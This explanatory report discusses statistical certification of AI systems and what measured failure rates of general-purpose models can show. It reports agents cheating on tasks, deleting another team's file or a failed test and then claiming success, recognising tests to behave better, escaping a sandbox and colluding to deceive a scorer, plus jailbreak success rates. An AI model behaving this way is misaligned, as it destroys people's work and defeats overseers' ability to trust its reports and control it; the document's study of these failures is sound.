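The one-in-a-billion figure comes almost entirely from the assumed bell curve. If the standard deviation in the example were 0.06 instead of 0.05, the threshold would be five standard deviations from the average and the failure probability would be about 290 times as high. As with the emergency injector measurements, passing a test for a bell curve doesn't show that the data follow the curve that far from the average.

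A network could also fail in a narrow region unrelated to the rest of the curve. The disturbed copies could easily miss such a region, just as a small sample of injectors could miss a badly fitted spring. Levy and Perl acknowledge that their method would then certify an unsafe system.

Language models often violate the assumption that confidences follow a bell curve, even after rescaling, as researchers found when they added random typing errors to sentences. RoMA's estimates were still close to the true figures. It put the share of harmless errors at 94.44 and 93.94 percent, while an exhaustive check found 94.61 and 93.84 percent. That is accurate enough for a claim about a 6 percent failure rate. But an error of 0.1 percentage points is a million times as large as a limit of one in a billion, so these comparisons don't support using RoMA for such limits.

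If the data don't fit a bell curve, Levy and Perl suggest checking every possible disturbance, which is rarely feasible, or changing the domain until the data do fit. For language models, they suggest replacing words with synonyms instead of introducing typing errors. The certificate would be mathematically sound for the new domain, but it wouldn't cover the typing errors people still make. The domain should be based on how people use the system, as it is in functional trustworthiness, rather than chosen to suit the mathematics.

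gRoMA's use of Hoeffding's inequality has the opposite problem of being far too cautious. Even if every RoMA result were zero, 10,000 images would give a 99 percent upper bound of 1.5 percent. The table compares the number of images gRoMA needs in this best case with the number of clean trials in a zero-failure test.

| Failure probability to rule out, 99% confidence | gRoMA images | Clean trials |
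|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 23,000 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.3 million | 4,603 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 23 billion | 460,515 |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion billion | 4.6 billion |

Levy and Perl's main example is an automatic emergency braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion hours. They say that the developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the required sample size in advance, but they don't give the result. Testing 2.3 billion billion images at a million a second would take about 73,000 years, and each image would need its own set of disturbed copies. The example includes no measured failure rate for any braking system.

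Hoeffding's inequality also accounts only for random variation in which images gRoMA sampled. It assumes each RoMA result is exact, so any error in the bell curve carries over into the certificate, and adding more images does not correct it.

Another weakness is that gRoMA runs RoMA only on images that the network classifies correctly. If the network misses 2 percent of pedestrians in undisturbed images, gRoMA leaves those images out of the calculation, and the braking system could in principle still get its certificate. A functional trustworthiness test would count each miss as an error. RoMA could supplement that test by measuring how sensitive the correct answers are to noise, but it can't replace it.

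The units also differ, because the limit is a rate per hour and gRoMA estimates a probability per disturbed image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If one image in a billion led to a failure, independently of the others, the system would fail about once in 9,300 hours. As with the runway detector, the real rate depends on how errors cluster, which can't be measured by testing single images.

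Levy and Perl divide the limit among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, and weight each by how often it occurs. But glare from a low sun through a scratched lens may be much worse than glare or scratches alone. The ISO draft's rule is better because it requires developers to test meaningful combinations of disturbances as well as single ones.

The comparison with aviation doesn't support the proposal either. The FAA's calculation excludes software errors, but Levy and Perl take their limit from flight controls and present it as proof that complex systems can meet a numerical threshold. Their certificate would therefore hold a neural network to a stricter standard than regulators apply to ordinary aircraft software, with a fitted curve as the evidence. It also doesn't cover attackers or inputs outside the chosen domain.

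### Importance sampling for rare failures

Developers can estimate very low failure probabilities without fitting a curve if they make failures more common in the test and correct for it afterwards. The ISO draft includes two approaches of this kind, simulation that generates rare events and multi-level splitting, which Mumm and colleagues used for automatic landing. Importance sampling is the simplest to explain. The tester draws inputs from a distribution g that favours dangerous conditions instead of the real distribution f, and gives each failure a weight:

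failure probability ≈ (1/n) × sum of f(x) ÷ g(x) over all inputs x that failed.

If a condition is 1,000 times as common in the test as in real use, each failure under that condition counts as one thousandth of a failure.

Suppose a camera's brightness error follows a bell curve, and a network fails whenever an image is more than five standard deviations too bright. The true failure probability is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the tester centres the curve on that failure threshold instead, about half of the test images fail. If the tester then weights the results to correct for the shift, 10,000 images give an estimate with a standard error of about 2.4 percent of the true probability. Ordinary sampling would need about six billion images to be as precise.

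This works because the tester knew where the failures were. Suppose the network also fails on images more than four standard deviations too dark. The shifted test would practically never produce such an image, so the estimate would stay at 1 in 3.5 million with the same small standard error, and the tester would see no sign of a problem. The true failure probability would be about 1 in 31,000, roughly 110 times the estimate.

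Drawing some images from the real distribution is a partial safeguard, but the tester would need about 95,000 of them for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one failure caused by darkness. Searching for failures first, as Lee and colleagues did for collision avoidance, can also show where to sample, but it can miss failures too. The ISO draft says that statistical methods of this kind, unlike formal proofs, "are not sound", though they can explore more of the input space.

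Computing the weights also requires knowing the real probability of every input the tester draws. Engineers can measure how often a given brightness or crosswind occurs, but nobody has such a distribution for the text people type into a general-purpose model.

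## General-purpose AI models: what a measured failure rate can and cannot show

Nobody knows how often each kind of request reaches a general-purpose model, but outside testers still publish failure rates. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, cheat on ordinary work. The rates ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test supports a much narrower claim about Astra than a 0.8 percent failure rate in general use.

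### Twenty-five situations

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the cheating rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

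Repeating a scenario shows how consistently an agent behaves in it, but not how the agent would behave in a scenario that wasn't tested. Suppose a tester runs each of the 25 scenarios 20 times, and runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5. By the clustering formula for glucose monitors, the 500 runs contain as much information as 48 independent ones, and more repeats could never raise that above 50.

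If an agent cheated in none of the 25 scenarios, the 95 percent upper limit on the share of situations in which it usually cheats would still be about 11 percent. That limit holds only if the scenarios are a random sample of the work agents do. But Gray Swan's researchers write the scenarios to test for cheating, so the rate in everyday work could be much higher or lower.

Ranking models depends less on the choice of scenarios, because every model faces the same ones and an unusually tempting set tends to raise all the rates together. If two models were equally prone to cheating, the chance that a particular one would do better in at least 20 of the 25 scenarios would be about 1 in 500. The test can therefore show that Astra cheats less than Gemini 3.8 Flash in scenarios like these. It's less useful for comparing the best models. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with a confidence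 interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its true rate could be close to Astra's measured rate or almost ten times as high.

How models rank can also change with the type of test. Google's newest models cheated more often than OpenAI's but were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

Measured cheating rates vary widely even on one benchmark. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three audits of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs, another study found it in 3.4 percent of successful runs, and the security company Dreadnode found it in 37.1 percent of successful runs. The audits covered different models and didn't all use the same denominator. Agents passed 41.5 percent of tasks in Dreadnode's audit,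 so passes that involved cheating made up about 15 percent of all runs.

### Failures at scale

Suppose a developer tests 30,000 conversations that represent real use and finds no failures. The 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is then 1 in 10,000. If the model handles 100 million conversations a day, a failure rate at that limit would mean 10,000 failures a day. To support a limit of one failure a day, the developer would need about 300 million conversations without a failure.

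Whether 10,000 failures a day is acceptable depends on how serious the failures are. A wrong date in a history essay is a nuisance, while working instructions for a nerve agent could kill many people. Aviation regulators set a separate limit on the failure rate for each class of severity. A single cheating rate for an AI model, by contrast, counts a harmless shortcut the same as a deleted file.

Testing each request once can also miss rare failures, because a model's answers to the same request vary. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get around the safeguards. They first recorded one answer to each request, with the model choosing the most likely word at every step, and then generated 10,000 answers to each with the normal random variation.

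| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe after one answer but not after 10,000. A ranking based on single answers may therefore not hold for a service that receives the same request thousands of times.

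### Repeated attacks

Attackers can keep trying until something works. If each try has a 0.1 percent chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63 percent.

In a month-long public contest run with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models misbehave. That is about 3.4 percent per attempt. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have a 97 percent chance of producing at least one success. This fits Towards AI's report that attackers broke nearly all the agents within 10 to 100 attempts.

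Real attempts are not independent, and attackers differ in skill. In the tracker's public red-teaming figures, 4,508 people invited to attack the models made 5.7 million attempts, an average of about 1,260 each, and 2.8 percent of the attempts succeeded. If everyone had made that many attempts, with the same independent chance of success each time, practically everyone would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 did, with an average of 133 successes each. Some participants probably gave up early, while others found a method that worked and reused it.

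The average failure rate per attempt is therefore a poor guide to what a skilled and persistent attacker can do. A claim about safeguards would be more informative if it gave the share of attackers who succeed within a stated number of attempts. Even that share could rise quickly if someone published a working method, because unskilled people could copy it.

### The missing operational profile

Testers can learn more about ordinary use by studying real conversations. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) analysed 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2 percent contained a severe case of the agent evading monitoring, and about 2 percent contained a severe case of the agent overstating its success. In one session, the agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted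 the set of tests.

If the sessions were independent, the 95 percent margin of error on each rate would be about 0.3 percentage points. For these users, the sessions are better evidence than invented scenarios. But they came from a public dataset and from Transluce's own work, so they may not represent other programmers, and they provide little evidence of how a model behaves when it advises patients.

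The rate can also depend heavily on the wording of a request. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Dreadnode's study ran 22 models on 23 tasks with three sets of instructions. Stricter rules against cheating reduced its frequency from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more under the strictest instructions.

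A measured failure rate also depends on the test environment and the difficulty of the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, on tasks that offered shortcuts such as skipping a check or tampering with the scoring. Simple changes to the environment that made cheating harder cut the cheating rate by 87.7 percent, from about 6.5 to 0.8 percent. Models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

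A measured failure rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and tasks. This is a bigger problem for a developer who sells one model for every purpose than for a hospital that uses it only to summarise discharge notes. The hospital can keep the instructions constant, collect a random sample of its own notes and have clinicians check the summaries. The FDA took a similar approach when it restricted IDx-DR to one camera and one group of patients.

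### Errors by automated graders

People can't read millions of answers, so testers often use another model to grade them. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) checked such a grader against human reviewers and found it highly effective at detecting cheating in programming tasks in unambiguous cases.

When failures are rare, most of the answers a good grader flags may be false alarms, as with a screening test for a rare disease. If a model fails once in 10,000 answers and the grader wrongly flags 1 good answer in 1,000, only about 1 flagged answer in 11 will be a real failure. Human reviewers can remove the false alarms by reading every flagged answer.

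Missed failures are harder to find because reviewers would have to read answers that the grader passed. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of those answers is a missed failure, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 and find none. NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, but warns that its software may have missed others. NIST says its figures are not an "absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

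Grader errors matter even more when testers look for one bad answer among thousands. If the grader that Angell and colleagues used wrongly labelled 1 safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63 percent of requests that the model always answered safely would appear to have produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000. Olmo-3-7B's result of 17.9 percent suggests that the grader's error rate on its answers was much lower. But an error rate of 1 in 50,000, spread evenly over the requests, would be enough to produce the whole 17.9 percent.

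### New versions and shared failures

Gray Swan's tracker lists five new models that Google and OpenAI released between 10 and 18 November 2026. A result for one version may be a poor guide to the next. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent, but an update could also make a model worse.

Measured failure rates can't always show progress either. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in AISI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 percent and GPT-5.6-Sol in 12.6 percent. With 475 runs per model, differences this small could easily be due to chance, even if all the runs were independent.

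Developers can at least repeat an automated test on every version of a model. But once they have used the results to improve the model, the test becomes weaker evidence, as with the recorded runway images.

Copies of a model can also fail together, like cars in a driverless fleet, and communication between agents can make this worse. Faisal describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. If each agent independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the rules, testers would expect about one of the 1,200 to do so. That calculation does not hold when one agent can pass a method to the others.

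### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that agents explicitly reason about how to fool graders. It also cites Anthropic's work on how Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested on web search.

Researchers have found that recent models can often recognise tests, but how much this changes their behaviour varies widely. In some studies the effect is barely measurable, while in others a model misbehaves several times as often when it treats the situation as real. Some of these studies compare runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test with runs in which it wrote that the situation was real. Those runs may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in misbehaviour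 test recognition caused.

A product that detects when it is being tested can mislead a regulator, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed a "defeat device" in these cars. The software detected an official emissions test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and only then switched on the full emission controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed this, because the software would have switched on the full controls each time.

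The same can happen with a failure rate. Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of test conversations as tests and never fails in those, but fails once in every 1,000 other conversations. Testers will measure a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the rate in real use. A larger test of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

Researchers exposed the difference in Volkswagen's emissions by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads, and the EU later added road tests to its approval process. The closest equivalent for AI is to study real sessions, as Zhang did, although this finds many failures only after release. The cause may also be harder to detect in an AI model. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that made cars behave differently in tests, and investigators could look for it in the code. A model may learn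 to do the same without anyone intending it, and there is no separate piece of code to find.

### Better error bars

Some of these problems have partial solutions, the simplest of which is to report the uncertainty correctly. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software package for analysing model tests, cites Miller's 2024 finding that standard errors can more than triple once the calculation accounts for repeated answers to the same question. If the standard error is three times as large, a tester needs about nine times as many independent questions to get the same precision.

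The usual formula also fails on small tests. It assumes that the average result follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when there are few questions or almost no failures. If a model has no failures on 100 questions, the formula gives a failure rate of 0 percent with a margin of error of zero, while the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 percent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that the formula's intervals on small tests contain the true value less often than they should, for both independent and clustered questions. In simple cases, other standard methods work as well as Bayesian ones.

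Correct error bars would make many comparisons between models less misleading. They account for chance in which questions are chosen and how the model answers them, but they can't correct for an unrepresentative test, a biased grader or a model that recognises the test.

### Estimating and forecasting rare behaviour

A language model calculates the probability of every word in its own answers, so Angell and colleagues can use importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one particular request. Using importance sampling on users' requests would require knowing the real probabilities of those requests.

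In one method, researchers make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They collect answers from this version and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

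The comparison is less convincing for the rarest failures because Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers per request. If the true probability of a harmful answer were 1 in 10,000, that sample would contain only one on average. The estimate will also usually be too low if the unsafe version rarely produces some kinds of harmful answer that the original gives. Mixing the two versions reduces this risk. An outside tester would need access to the model's internal workings, which companies with closed models would have to provide.

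In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how dangerous the worst request will be when a model receives far more requests than anyone tested. They measure the probability of a harmful answer for each test request. They find that if only 1 request in n has a probability above p, then −ln(−ln p) rises roughly in a straight line with ln n. They fit the line to the ten most dangerous test requests and extend it to larger n.

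Suppose 1 request in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 100,000 requests will have a chance of about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1 in 60. A developer could use this extrapolation to learn that a model is dangerous at scale even if it gave no harmful answers in the test.

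Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 10 chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the most dangerous request, 72 percent were within a factor of ten, and 34 percent were too low. The average error for that request was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

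The forecast is sensitive to the few test requests with the highest probabilities of failure. If the 1-in-1,000 request in the example had a probability of 1 in 32,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 requests would fall from 1 in 60 to 1 in 340. The forecast also assumes that future requests come from the same source as the test requests. The simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's answers, whereas real ones do. The method is therefore more useful for deciding when to investigate a model before a wider release than for certifying a failure rate.

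### Probabilities in safety cases

Developers can also combine test results with other evidence in a safety case. Researchers have proposed safety cases for frontier models, some with probabilities attached to the steps of the argument. The early published examples were mostly templates and sketches with illustrative numbers.

A case about misuse might estimate the number of successful attacks a year as

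people who try × share who get past the safeguards × share of those who then cause harm.

If 1,000 people a year try to get past a model's safeguards, 1 percent succeed, and 1 percent of those cause harm, there will be one successful attack every ten years on average. Of these three numbers, only the share who get past the safeguards is easy to test, and it has to be a share of people, not of attempts. Suppose the developer measured a 1 percent success rate per attempt and mistook it for the share of people. If each person made 100 independent attempts, 63 percent would get through, and the correct estimate would be about six successful attacks a year.

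Doubts about separate assumptions also add up, as they do when combining confidence bounds on an injector's parts. Assessors who are 95 percent sure of each of five independent assumptions should be only 77 percent sure of all five. A second line of argument can raise their confidence, but not by much if it relies on the same tests. Writing down the probabilities at least lets outside reviewers challenge them, as with driverless cars.

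### What governments ask for

In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets the US government review frontier models before release. The review period is 30 days, cut from 90 in an earlier draft, according to PPC Land. Fortune (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary. Thirty days is enough to run and grade millions of automated tests, so the time limit is a smaller obstacle than the lack of an operational profile and reliable grading.

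The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) followed on 29 September 2026. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to four layers of oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company should have controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The accord creates no new legal requirements.

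The companies later agreed to dates, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

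Neither the four layers nor the dated commitments include a maximum failure rate, a confidence level or a minimum number of tests. The EU's AI Act doesn't set a numerical accuracy limit for high-risk systems either. Under the accord, the companies could put numbers in their own minimum standards, but each would then choose the limit it has to meet. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's company sells AI audits, so it has an interest in stricter rules for them, but the question is fair because nobody has set a common standard for the audits.

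The auditors assess whether a company's controls work, which is easier to test than whether a model is safe. For example, a company might claim that its monitor catches at least 95 percent of an agent's attempts to tamper with its own tests. As with the runway detector's monitor, catching all 59 of 59 independent, realistic staged attempts would support the claim with 95 percent confidence for attempts of that kind.
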